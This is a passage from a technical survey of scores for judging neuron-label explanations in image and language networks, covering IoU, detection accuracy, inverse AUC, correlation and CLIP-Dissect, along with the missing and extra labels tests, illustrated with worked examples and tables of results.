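IoU also can't distinguish between formulas that cover the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of a unit that the older search labelled "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This label suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such scene. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU and doesn't suggest anything about ball pits in dining rooms.

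Mu and Andreas inspected the longer formulas of 128 units by hand and judged 88 of them meaningful. Fifty of these combined obviously related concepts, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 combined concepts that seem unrelated in meaning but share a visual feature. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. The remaining ten narrowed a concept down, as in "water that is not blue". A long formula can therefore be a clumsy description of something simple, and IoU alone doesn't distinguish it from a coincidental combination of concepts.

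### Detection accuracy and activation coverage

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to judging formulas by the same score the search maximises. They propose *detection accuracy*, the share of images containing the label in which the unit is on somewhere inside the labelled region. This is precision counted over images, and one overlapping pixel is enough for an image to count.

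They compared single concepts with formulas of three concepts in four networks. The formula had a higher IoU for at least 99.8% of the units in every network, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43% to 61%. When they extended the formulas to ten concepts in ResNet-18, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell.

La Rosa and colleagues later used the same name for precision over pixels and renamed the version over images *samples coverage*. They call recall over pixels *activation coverage*. Pixel-level detection accuracy and activation coverage are thus the two halves of the overlap: both count the pixels where unit and label coincide, and divide by the size of the label and of the unit's mask respectively. Their averages for ResNet18 at the standard cutoff are:

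| Measure | What it is | Single concepts | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | recall, pixels | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Detection accuracy | precision, pixels | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Samples coverage | precision, images | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IoU | both, pixels | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Formulas lower precision over images but raise it over pixels, so the finding that long formulas score worse on detection accuracy depends on counting images rather than pixels. La Rosa and colleagues observe that most of the single-concept labels are scenes. A scene label covers the whole picture, so any activation in the picture counts as a detection, even though it leaves most of the label's pixels uncovered.

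Much of the gain in IoU from single-concept labels to formulas seems to come from better balance between recall and precision, since neither average in the table rises by much. If every single-concept label had the average recall of 0.14 and precision of 0.15, IoU would be 0.08, but the actual mean is 0.05. Many of these labels must therefore have much higher recall than precision, or the reverse. For formulas, the same calculation gives 0.09, close to the actual mean of 0.08.

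Reporting both precision and recall is useful even when the labels come from different sources. In La Rosa and Gilpin's work with open vocabularies, labels from one segmentation model had an IoU of 0.316 in the lowest range of activations, compared with 0.294 for human annotations. Recall was 0.75 for the model's labels and 0.65 for the human annotations, while precision was about 0.35 for both, so the higher IoU came from labels that covered more of the unit's activity.

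Makinwa and colleagues also argue that detection accuracy is more informative because it predicts how well the network performs. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the images where the unit was on and the label was present. Across units with three-concept formulas, this accuracy correlated at 0.49 with detection accuracy and at 0.12 with IoU. This is weak evidence about the labels themselves, because the networks classify scenes and a unit may detect a scene consistently just because the scene is easy to recognise.

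Makinwa and colleagues also tried using detection accuracy within the search. When they used it to choose among the candidates with the best IoU, 438 of 512 units received a single concept, and the correlation with the network's accuracy fell to 0.36. This reflects precision's bias towards narrow labels, as with "dog" for the pet unit. They then used IoU to choose the concepts and detection accuracy only to decide when to stop adding them. The correlation rose to 0.53, and the number of units with a single concept fell to 245. In 179 of those cases, they judged that the one concept summed up what the longer formula had described.

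## Scores that use the whole range of activations

Precision, recall, F1 and IoU depend on an activation cutoff. Other scores use the activation values or their ranking. Most of these treat a whole image as one input, so they first reduce a convolutional channel's activation map to a single number, usually its average.

The scores below all use the same ten images, three of which show dogs. People labeled the images, and the "dog score" is a model's estimate of the probability that an image shows a dog.

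| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog score | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

### Inverse AUC, AUC and AUPRC

*Inverse AUC* is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. With *a* for the activation, *c* for the label, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ for the number of images with and without the concept, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines it as

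$$\text{inverse AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]\right)$$

The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The dog in image 1 wins all seven of its comparisons and the dog in image 3 wins six. The dog in image 6 ties with four images and loses to three, which gives it two points. The score is 15/21, or 0.71. An unrelated concept scores 0.5 on average and a perfect match scores 1. The score needs no activation cutoff, and it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the activations.

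*AUC* swaps the roles of the unit and the concept. It measures how often an image on which the unit is on has a higher concept score than an image on which it is off, so it still needs an activation cutoff. If the unit is on for the top three images, the dog scores put 20 of the 21 pairs in the right order, and the AUC is 0.95. In the remaining pair, image 2 has a lower dog score than image 6. With yes-or-no labels instead of graded scores, AUC equals balanced accuracy (0.76 here) and has the same weakness for broad labels.

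*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, also needs an activation cutoff. It lowers a threshold through the concept scores, computes recall *R* and precision *P* at each step, and adds up the precision weighted by the gain in recall:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

In the example, the thresholds 0.9 and 0.8 each add a third to recall at a precision of 1. The threshold 0.7 adds image 6, where the unit is off, so recall doesn't change. At 0.4, recall reaches 1 with a precision of 3/4, and the sum is 0.92. With yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to *RP* + (1 − *R*)α, where α is the activation cutoff. When α is small, this is nearly recall times precision, so a label that is too broad or too narrow scores lower. The chance level is α, so scores at different cutoffs are not comparable.

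*Inverse AUPRC* instead ranks the images by activation, so it needs no cutoff. Starting from the strongest activation, it calculates the share of images so far that show dogs each time it reaches a dog image, then averages those shares. This gives 0.66 for the example. Its chance level is the concept frequency *p*, so it slightly favours common concepts.

### Labelling units by inverse AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, by Kirill Bykov and colleagues, introduces INVERT, a labelling method based on inverse AUC. It needs labels only for whole images and works for any unit with a scalar output. INVERT averages each activation map and computes the inverse AUC for each concept and for its negation. It then builds longer formulas, up to a chosen length, with the same kind of step-by-step search as compositional explanations.

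Their definition scores ties as zero instead of half a point, which lowers the score in the example from 0.71 to 0.62. For a sparse unit that is exactly zero on 90% of images, an unrelated concept scores about 0.10 under this rule instead of 0.5. Averaging over a map makes exact zeros less common, but giving ties half a point is safer.

#### The significance test

Inverse AUC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two groups differ, so INVERT can attach a p-value to a label. In an example from Bykov and colleagues, a deliberately poor label for a unit in a vision transformer has a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels all have p-values below 0.005.

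How demanding the test is depends on the size of the concept. If unit and concept are unrelated, and ties are rare, the standard deviation of inverse AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

Most of their experiments use the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which include 50 images for each of 1,000 classes and are also grouped into 473 broader categories. For a single class, the standard deviation of the inverse AUC is 0.041, so any value above 0.58 is significant at the 5% level. For a category that covers half the images, any value above 0.505 is significant.

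The test also does not correct for picking the best of 1,473 concepts. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for a single class from 0.58 to about 0.67. INVERT's labels usually score well above that, but longer formulas involve far more candidates. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses learning theory to address the same problem by bounding the generalisation gap, the difference between a label's score on the probe dataset and on new data. The bound holds for any set of concepts, but it does not account for relations between them, so it may be looser than necessary.

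### How a rare concept can score 0.99

A single ImageNet class contains 50 of the 50,000 validation images, or 0.1%. If a unit has an inverse AUC of 0.99 for that class, a class image outranks 99% of the other 49,950 images on average. The remaining 1% is still about 500 images, ten times the size of the class. The table shows three ways to get this score.

| How the 50 class images rank | In the top 50 | In the top 250 | IoU for the top 50 | Inverse AUPRC |
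|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 come first, one is in the middle of the list | 49 | 49 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Activations follow two bell curves of equal width | 25 | 37 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All 50 come just after the top 1% of other images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The standard cutoff is the top 0.5%, which here is 250 images. In the second row, which is probably the most realistic, 85% of those images don't show the class. In the last row, none of the 400 images that activate the unit most strongly match the label.

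Like informedness for the Monarch unit, inverse AUC hides this because it counts false alarms only as a share of the many images without the concept. The score still correctly shows whether the concept tends to raise the unit's activation, but not what a high activation means.

### Limits on concept size

The same effect biases INVERT towards narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues labelled 50 random units in each of four networks and found that the highest scores usually came from a single class. They therefore let the user set a minimum concept frequency, and tried 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%. Broader labels had lower scores, although longer formulas recovered some of the loss.

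For one unit in ResNet18, broader labels score lower. Its label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of images and scores 0.96. If labels must cover at least 0.5% of images, the label becomes a formula about trucks and recreational vehicles that excludes pickups, and scores 0.92. With a minimum of 1%, it becomes a formula about motor vehicles and public transport that excludes cars, and scores 0.82. All three are plausible descriptions, and the score isn't enough to determine which is right, because it would fall with breadth in any case. Choosing the minimum frequency is therefore much like choosing the activation cutoff.

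Without a minimum, formulas can make the problem worse. A formula that matches only the image with the unit's strongest activation has an inverse AUC of exactly 1. This may explain why scores jumped for a ResNet18 trained on scenes, whose images have many labels that AND can combine. Going from one concept to two raised the mean inverse AUC in the last layer from 0.90 to 0.997, while the labels' mean IoU fell from 0.006 to 0.002.

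### INVERT compared with IoU

Bykov and colleagues first compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct label is the class they predict. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of units and Network Dissection for about 19%. This test suits INVERT much better because an output unit has one value per image and no map to compare with a mask. The standard cutoff also turns each unit on for five times as many images as its class has. For two networks that detect or outline objects, and so do have maps, the methods were nearly level, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% for both on the other.

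Hidden units have no known correct label, so the methods are compared by their labels' scores. The table gives the mean inverse AUC and mean IoU of each method's single-concept labels in networks trained on scenes.

| Layer | INVERT, inverse AUC | INVERT, IoU | Network Dissection, inverse AUC | Network Dissection, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer 4 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.058 |
| ResNet18, layer 3 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.012 |
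| DenseNet161, features | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.036 |
| DenseNet161, dense block 4 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.015 |

Each method necessarily does best on the score it maximises, so the size of its loss on the other score is more interesting. In layer 4 of ResNet18, labels chosen by IoU still score well on inverse AUC, but labels chosen by inverse AUC lose nine tenths of the available IoU, a pattern that rare concepts would produce.

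Across all concepts with an IoU above zero, the two scores had a small positive correlation, between 0.21 and 0.34 depending on the layer. Taking the logarithm of IoU raised the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.41.

The two scores disagree most for a unit in layer 3 of ResNet18. IoU labels it "car", and inverse AUC labels it "ocean", a concept with an IoU of 0. Yet ocean scenes are among the images with the unit's highest average activation, and car scenes barely raise its activation. Bykov and colleagues take this as evidence against IoU.

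The case is weaker than it looks. IoU scores in that layer average 0.012 and hardly vary, so "car" would have fallen far below the 0.04 acceptance threshold and Network Dissection would have left the unit unlabelled. The two methods also summarise the activation map differently. On a 7×7 map, a single peak of 10 averages 0.20, while a uniform activation of 0.3 averages 0.30. A unit that responds weakly all over the sea and strongly to small parts of cars would therefore get "ocean" from the average and "car" from the top 0.5% of locations, and both labels would be accurate. Replacing the average with the maximum could reverse INVERT's choice, so although inverse AUC needs no cutoff, the label it gives depends on how the map is reduced to one number.

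A unit in layer 4 is better evidence for preferring inverse AUC to IoU. The concepts with the highest inverse AUCs for this unit, "throne room", "apse" and "fur", resemble its most activating images, while those with the highest IoUs, "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", don't. But this comparison uses only one unit and four images.

### Mean activation difference

The *mean activation difference* (MAD) is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the rest:

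$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

In this example, the mean activation on images with the concept minus the mean on images without it is 13/3 − 7/7 = 3.33. This difference is in the unit's own scale, so it must be normalized before units can be compared. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the standard deviation of the activations on images without the concept, which gives 2.36.

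Inverse AUC often saturates. Once every image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than every image without it, the score is 1, however large the margin is. MAD continues to grow with the margin. For this reason, LINE, a method in which a language model proposes labels and tries to improve them, uses the average activation on generated images as its search signal.

MAD does not measure how many of the unit's strong activations the concept accounts for. A label that applied to image 1 alone would have a MAD of 8.89, far above that of "dog". The score therefore favours narrow labels, a weakness it shares with inverse AUC.

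### Pearson correlation

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Both can be graded, so it requires no cutoff at all:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

With yes-or-no labels it is closely related to MAD:

$$r = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_a}$$

In the example, the unit's standard deviation σ is 3 and *p* is 0.3, so *r* = 3.33 × 0.458/3 = 0.51. The square root is small for rare concepts. If a rare concept accounts for only a small part of what drives the unit, σ stays large, so the correlation is low even when the MAD is high. A unit that is active only on the concept gets a correlation of 1 however rare the concept is, because σ shrinks along with *p*.

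A few large activations largely determine the correlation. The formula multiplies each activation's difference from the mean by the label's difference from its mean, then sums the products. Image 1 alone contributes 80% of that sum. If the activation on image 2, which shows no dog, rises from 4 to 20, the correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.08, while inverse AUC falls only from 0.71 to 0.67.

Whether to use raw activations or their ranks depends on the purpose. With raw activations, a stray extreme value can ruin the score of a good label. Ranking reduces this problem but discards the size of the differences between activations. If 4 and 20 are adjacent values, ranking treats the step between them as no bigger than any other change of one place. Yet the next layer multiplies activations by fixed weights, so an activation of 20 has five times the direct effect of an activation of 4.

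### Spearman correlation

*Spearman correlation* replaces activations and concept scores with their ranks and then computes the Pearson correlation. Tied values share their average rank, so each of the five zeros in the example has rank 3. The resulting correlation is 0.36. Extreme values have little effect on the score, but every image now has about the same influence, even though most images are irrelevant to the match between unit and concept.

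Spearman's problem with rare concepts follows from its link to inverse AUC. For yes-or-no labels and a unit without ties,

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\left(\text{inverse AUC}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Spearman correlation can score a slight trend among tens of thousands of near-zero activations higher than a perfect match among the highest activations. A unit that ranks every image of an ImageNet class above every other image has an inverse AUC of 1 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.055. A category that covers half the images and has an inverse AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, has a Spearman correlation of 0.087.

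### Cosine similarity

*Cosine similarity* is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means:

$$\cos(a,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

For the example, cosine similarity is 13/√(130 × 3), or 0.66. If a unit's mean activation is close to zero, the two scores nearly agree. Otherwise, cosine similarity favours labels that cover almost every image. In the example, adding 1 to all ten activations raises the score of a label that covers every image to 0.71, above the 0.69 for "dog".

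### Correlation as a test of prediction

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measure how well a label predicts a unit's activation on new images. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates the probability that each image shows the labelled concept. The score is the correlation between those estimates and the unit's real activations on a fifth of the probe dataset, held out from the labelling method (10,000 images for ImageNet).

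The paper's own labels are weighted sums of up to ten concepts, fitted to the unit's activations over the whole range. The concept values come from human labels or a second SigLIP model. The averages cover all units in the second-to-last layer. Network Dissection has no entry for the vision transformers (ViT) because their units have no activation maps in that layer.

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
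|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | n/a | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | n/a | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the unit's variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to under 4%, and even 0.38 corresponds to only about 14%. By this measure, most single-word labels explain very little of a unit's variation across ordinary images.

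Scoring by correlation favours the weighted sums, because they are fitted by minimising squared error, which is nearly the same as maximising correlation, while the older methods choose one concept to fit the strongest activations. The best column also uses SigLIP for both the explanations and the simulator, though as two different models. The weighted sums kept their lead when Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a simulator from another model family.

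They use an experiment on ResNet-50 to justify scoring the whole range. They set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured how much accuracy and loss changed on each image. The images in the top 0.2% of a unit's activations accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 2% for 10%, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. Like the masking experiment of La Rosa and colleagues, this indicates that weaker activations matter. It also supports emphasizing the strongest activations, since an image in the top 0.2% has nearly eight times the effect of an average one.

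One of their units responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The methods that use only the highest activations missed the animals.

The choice between correlation and inverse AUC can also change which labelling method looks best. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on 100 units from each of several networks. In a ResNet50 trained on scenes, Describe-and-Dissect, which captions image crops, tied with INVERT for the lowest inverse AUC (0.84) but had the highest correlation, more than twice that of CLIP-Dissect. They used generated images for inverse AUC and natural ones for correlation, so the formulas may not be the only cause of the different rankings.

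### The CLIP-Dissect score

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replace human labels with CLIP, another model that matches images with text. Their score starts from *weighted pointwise mutual information* (WPMI), which compares how well a concept *t* fits the set *B* of images that activate the unit most with how well it fits such sets in general:

$$\mathrm{WPMI}(t) = \log p(t\mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

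The first probability is the product of CLIP's probabilities for the concept over the images in *B*. The second is the average of that product over all units in the layer, and λ sets how much it counts. Because the size of *B* is arbitrary, their *SoftWPMI* gives each image *x* a probability *m*(*x*) of belonging to the set:

$$p(t\mid B) \;\to\; \prod_x \left[1 + m(x)\,(p(t\mid x) - 1)\right]$$

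In the example, let *m* be 1, 0.9 and 0.8 for the top three images and 0 for the rest, and use the dog scores as *p*(*t*|*x*). The factors are 0.90, 0.46 and 0.84, and their product is 0.35. If the average unit in the layer gets 0.05 for "dog" and λ is 1, the score is log(0.35/0.05) = 1.9. "Animal" might fit the same images better, with a product of 0.60. But if the average unit gets 0.30 for "animal", the score for that label is only 0.7. The second term thus penalizes labels that would suit any unit.

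The softening is slight in practice. With the settings in *CLIP-Dissect*, *m* falls from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, then drops to 0, so there is still a cutoff after 100 images. But the softening limits how much a mismatched image can lower the score. An image with no trace of the concept subtracts at most 6.2 if it is the strongest and 3.5 if it is the hundredth. Plain WPMI has no such limit, so a single odd image can rule out the right label. The limit helps when a concept has fewer than 100 images, as every ImageNet class does in the validation set.

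Oikarinen and Weng tested the formulas on ResNet-50's output units, with the 1,000 class names as candidates. SoftWPMI picked the right class for 95% of units, WPMI for 87% and cosine similarity for 16%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that don't activate the unit. CLIP's raw similarities may add to the problem, since they tend to be positive for almost any image and text, and subtracting the mean matters most in that case. Oikarinen and Weng tuned at least the WPMI settings on these same units, so the gaps between the formulas may be smaller for hidden units.

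A graded concept score can also match a unit to a concept that no image in the dataset contains. CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds, using the small photographs of CIFAR-100, which include no dogs. IoU would be 0 for all of these units. However, CLIP-Dissect depends on CLIP, which *CoSy* (2024) points out is itself hard to interpret.

### Cutoffs and locations

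Several of these scores avoid one cutoff but keep another.

| Score | Unit's activations | Concept | "Dog" in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse AUC, inverse AUPRC | graded | yes or no | 0.71, 0.66 |
| Mean activation difference | graded | yes or no | 3.33 |
| AUC, AUPRC | on or off | graded | 0.95, 0.92 |
| Pearson, Spearman, cosine | graded | either | 0.51, 0.36, 0.66 |
| SoftWPMI | nearly on or off | graded | 1.9 |

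When the concept labels are human yes-or-no judgments, only scores that use graded activations avoid an activation cutoff. This helps when comparing units whose concepts differ widely in frequency, because no single cutoff suits them all.

The image-level scores don't capture where in an image a unit responds. If horses in the probe dataset nearly always stand on grass, a unit that responds to horses and one that responds to the grass around them can have the same inverse AUC and the same correlation for "horse". IoU would distinguish the two units because their masks cover different parts of the image. Oikarinen and Weng name the loss of spatial information as the main limitation of CLIP-Dissect compared with earlier methods, and say that it makes simple patterns harder to detect.

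Because IoU depends on where a unit responds, it can be low even for a unit that reliably detects a concept. A unit that responds to the head of every horse and to nothing else could have an inverse AUC of 1 for "horse", but if the head makes up a tenth of the animal, the unit's IoU can't exceed 0.1. When a unit has a high inverse AUC and a low IoU, it's worth looking at the activation maps to see whether it responds to part of the object or to something beside it.

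## Testing a score by removing or adding concept labels

A useful score should be highest for the right label and lower for one that is too narrow or too broad. In the pet example, recall and precision each failed this requirement. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng, turns the requirement into an experiment that works for any score. The experimenter takes a unit whose correct concept is known, deletes some of the concept's labels or adds false ones, and checks whether the score falls.

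### A common form for evaluations

Scores have to work on the same data before they can be compared. The paper's framework, *NeuronEval*, reduces an evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. The *activation vector* **a** holds the unit's activations, and the *concept vector* **c** holds the probability that each input contains the concept, which is 0 or 1 for yes-or-no labels. A score is a function *s*(**a**, **c**). Evaluations can differ in the score, the source of the concept vector, the type of input (an image, a pixel or a piece of text) and the probe dataset.

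Oikarinen, Yan and Weng fit 19 earlier studies into this form, including some in which researchers show people a unit's top images and ask whether a label describes them. This method in effect measures recall, because it doesn't use images on which the unit is off.

The framework leaves out both studies that compare a label with a human-written description and explanations of how a unit affects the network's output. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng think the second omission may be more serious.

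### The two tests

The *missing labels test* keeps each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The *extra labels test* keeps all the true labels and adds about as many false ones. If the concept has frequency *p*, each unlabelled input gets a false label with probability *p*/(1 − *p*):

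$$c_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = 1 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/(1-p), \text{ if } c_i = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The result of either test is the share of units *K* whose score falls by more than 0.001:

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \mathbf{1}\left[\,s(a_k, c_k^{\pm}) - s(a_k, c_k) < -0.001\,\right]$$

The experimenters rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which halves any change in a correlation. A score passes if the share is above 90% in both tests. All falls larger than 0.001 count equally.

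The two-image dog example shows what the tests do to a unit that matches its concept only partly. The dog covers 11 of the 32 pixels, and three of the unit's four active pixels are on it. Deleting half the labels leaves 5.5 labelled pixels on average, 1.5 of them active. Adding 11 false labels spreads them over the other 21 pixels, one of which is active. Putting these average counts into the formulas gives:

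| Score | Correct labels | Half deleted | As many added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Only IoU falls both when correct labels are removed and when false labels are added. Recall can't fall when labels are added, and here it rises because a false label sometimes covers the remaining active pixel. Accuracy rises when correct labels are removed, because the unit is off at most of the dog's pixels and those pixels now count as agreement.

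Adding labels at random can also raise IoU, though. This happens whenever *b*/*d* is larger than the IoU, where *b* is the number of inputs where the unit is on and the concept is absent, and *d* is the number where the unit is off and the concept is absent. For grass, *b*/*d* is 3/21, or 0.14, and the IoU is 0.09, so doubling the labels at random raises the IoU to 0.11. The unit has no relation to grass, and the IoU rises because a larger random label overlaps more with the unit's activations. The tests therefore only make sense for a label that already fits much better than chance.

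### Eight settings and eighteen scores

The experiments use four datasets, with two sets of units for each:

- **ImageNet:** 1,400 output units of a vision transformer (1,000 classes and 400 broader categories), and the 2,048 units in a late hidden layer of ResNet-50.
- **Places365:** the 365 output units of a ResNet-18 and the 512 units in its last block.
- **CUB200**, a set of bird photographs with labels for attributes such as wing colour: 112 units in a *concept bottleneck model*, which a researcher trains to predict the attributes before the species, and 112 linear probes on CLIP's image features.
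- **OpenWebText**, text from web pages: output units for the 500 most common tokens (words or parts of words) in the language models GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL.

The correct concept of an output unit is the class or token it predicts. Hidden units have no predefined correct concept, so the experimenters gave each one the class or category with the highest IoU at a cutoff of 0.5%. They also simulated ideal units, which are on exactly when their concept is present, at five concept frequencies between 0.01% and 49.9%.

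The table gives the share of cases in which each score fell, averaged over the eight settings for real units and over the five frequencies for ideal ones. T&R stands for *top-and-random* sampling, which computes the score from 25 of the unit's strongest inputs and 25 random ones.

| Score | Missing, real | Extra, real | Missing, ideal | Extra, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
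| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 100% | 89.5% |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 100% | 60% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 100% | 60% |
| Correlation (T&R) | 87.8% | 60.3% | 100% | 43.6% |
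| Spearman (T&R) | 80.0% | 59.8% | 100% | 19.7% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | 60% | 100% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 60% | 69.7% |
| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | 67.2% | 44.1% |

Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass both tests. Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy and top-and-random sampling fail the test that adds labels. Precision, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy and the mean activation difference fail the test that removes them. Accuracy and Spearman correlation fail both.

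Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so a single random deletion lowers it about as often as it raises it. The 46% result is therefore close to the roughly 50% expected by chance.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call two scores borderline, WPMI and inverse AUPRC. When labels were added, WPMI never fell in three settings and nearly always fell in three others. They attribute the failures to a small λ, the weight of the penalty for labels that would suit any unit. This makes sense because at λ = 0 the score depends only on inputs where the unit is on, so, like recall, it is unaffected by labels added to other inputs. Inverse AUPRC fails only for the ideal unit that is on for 49.9% of inputs. Doubling the number of inputs labeled with such a concept labels almost every input, and then any ranking of the inputs has nearly perfect precision. Few visual concepts are that common,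 apart from some very general ones.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

For an ideal unit the arithmetic is short. These are the shares of inputs in each cell before and after each change:

| Labels | On, concept | On, no concept | Off, concept | Off, no concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Half deleted | p/2 | p/2 | 0 | 1 − p |
| As many added | p | 0 | p | 1 − 2p |

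IoU after deletion is *p*/2 divided by *p*, and after addition it is *p* divided by 2*p*. Both are one half, whatever the value of *p*. Accuracy adds the first and last cells, so it is 1 − *p*/2 after deletion and 1 − *p* after addition. The same substitution gives the other falls:

| Score | Fall when half are deleted | Fall when as many are added |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
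| Recall | 1/2 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | p/2 | p |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/4 | p / (2(1 − p)) |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | p / (2(2 − p)) | 1/4 |

For an ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the images, accuracy falls by 0.0005 and 0.001 in the two tests, while IoU falls by 0.5 in both. The falls whose formulas contain *p* are close to zero for rare concepts because the inputs where the unit is off and the concept is absent far outnumber the wrong labels. Inverse AUC has the same problem when labels are deleted, because the images that lose their label are a tiny share of all the images labeled as lacking the concept.

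Correlation also uses those inputs, but it divides by the standard deviation of the labels, which shrinks along with the concept. For an ideal unit it falls from 1 to

$$r^- = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2-p}}, \qquad r^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2-2p}}$$

Both approach 0.71 as *p* goes to zero, so correlation loses about 0.29 however rare the concept is.

The formulas also suggest a version of the tests without the arbitrary 0.001 cutoff. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng propose that a score should pass if it falls by at least some fixed positive amount at every concept frequency. F1 meets this condition for any amount below 1/3, but accuracy doesn't meet it for any positive amount.

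#### Small margins and sampling error

Accuracy still gives the ideal unit's correct label the highest score. It fails because the margin is tiny, which would hardly matter if researchers could measure scores exactly. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later paper by the same three researchers, gives bounds on the measurement error. For accuracy, with a 95% chance, the measured value is within

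$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true one, where *n* is the number of inputs. For IoU the formula is the same, but *n* counts only the inputs where the unit is on or the concept is present.

With 50,000 images and an ideal unit for a class of 50, the error bound is 0.006 for accuracy and 0.19 for IoU. Accuracy is therefore measured far more precisely, and it converges fastest in the paper's simulations. But the tests depend on detecting a fall in the score, and accuracy falls by at most 0.001, well inside its error bound, so its precision is little help in identifying a wrong label. IoU falls by more than twice its error bound.

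#### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes on the full dataset and fails on a top-and-random sample, and the reason is how few ordinary inputs the sample contains. Take an ideal unit with a concept frequency of 1%. The false labels cover about 1% of the inputs, so the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has one is

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$$

In the simulation, the score fell in 22.6% of runs. In the other runs, the sample contained none of the false labels, so no formula could have detected them.

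#### Spearman and tied ranks

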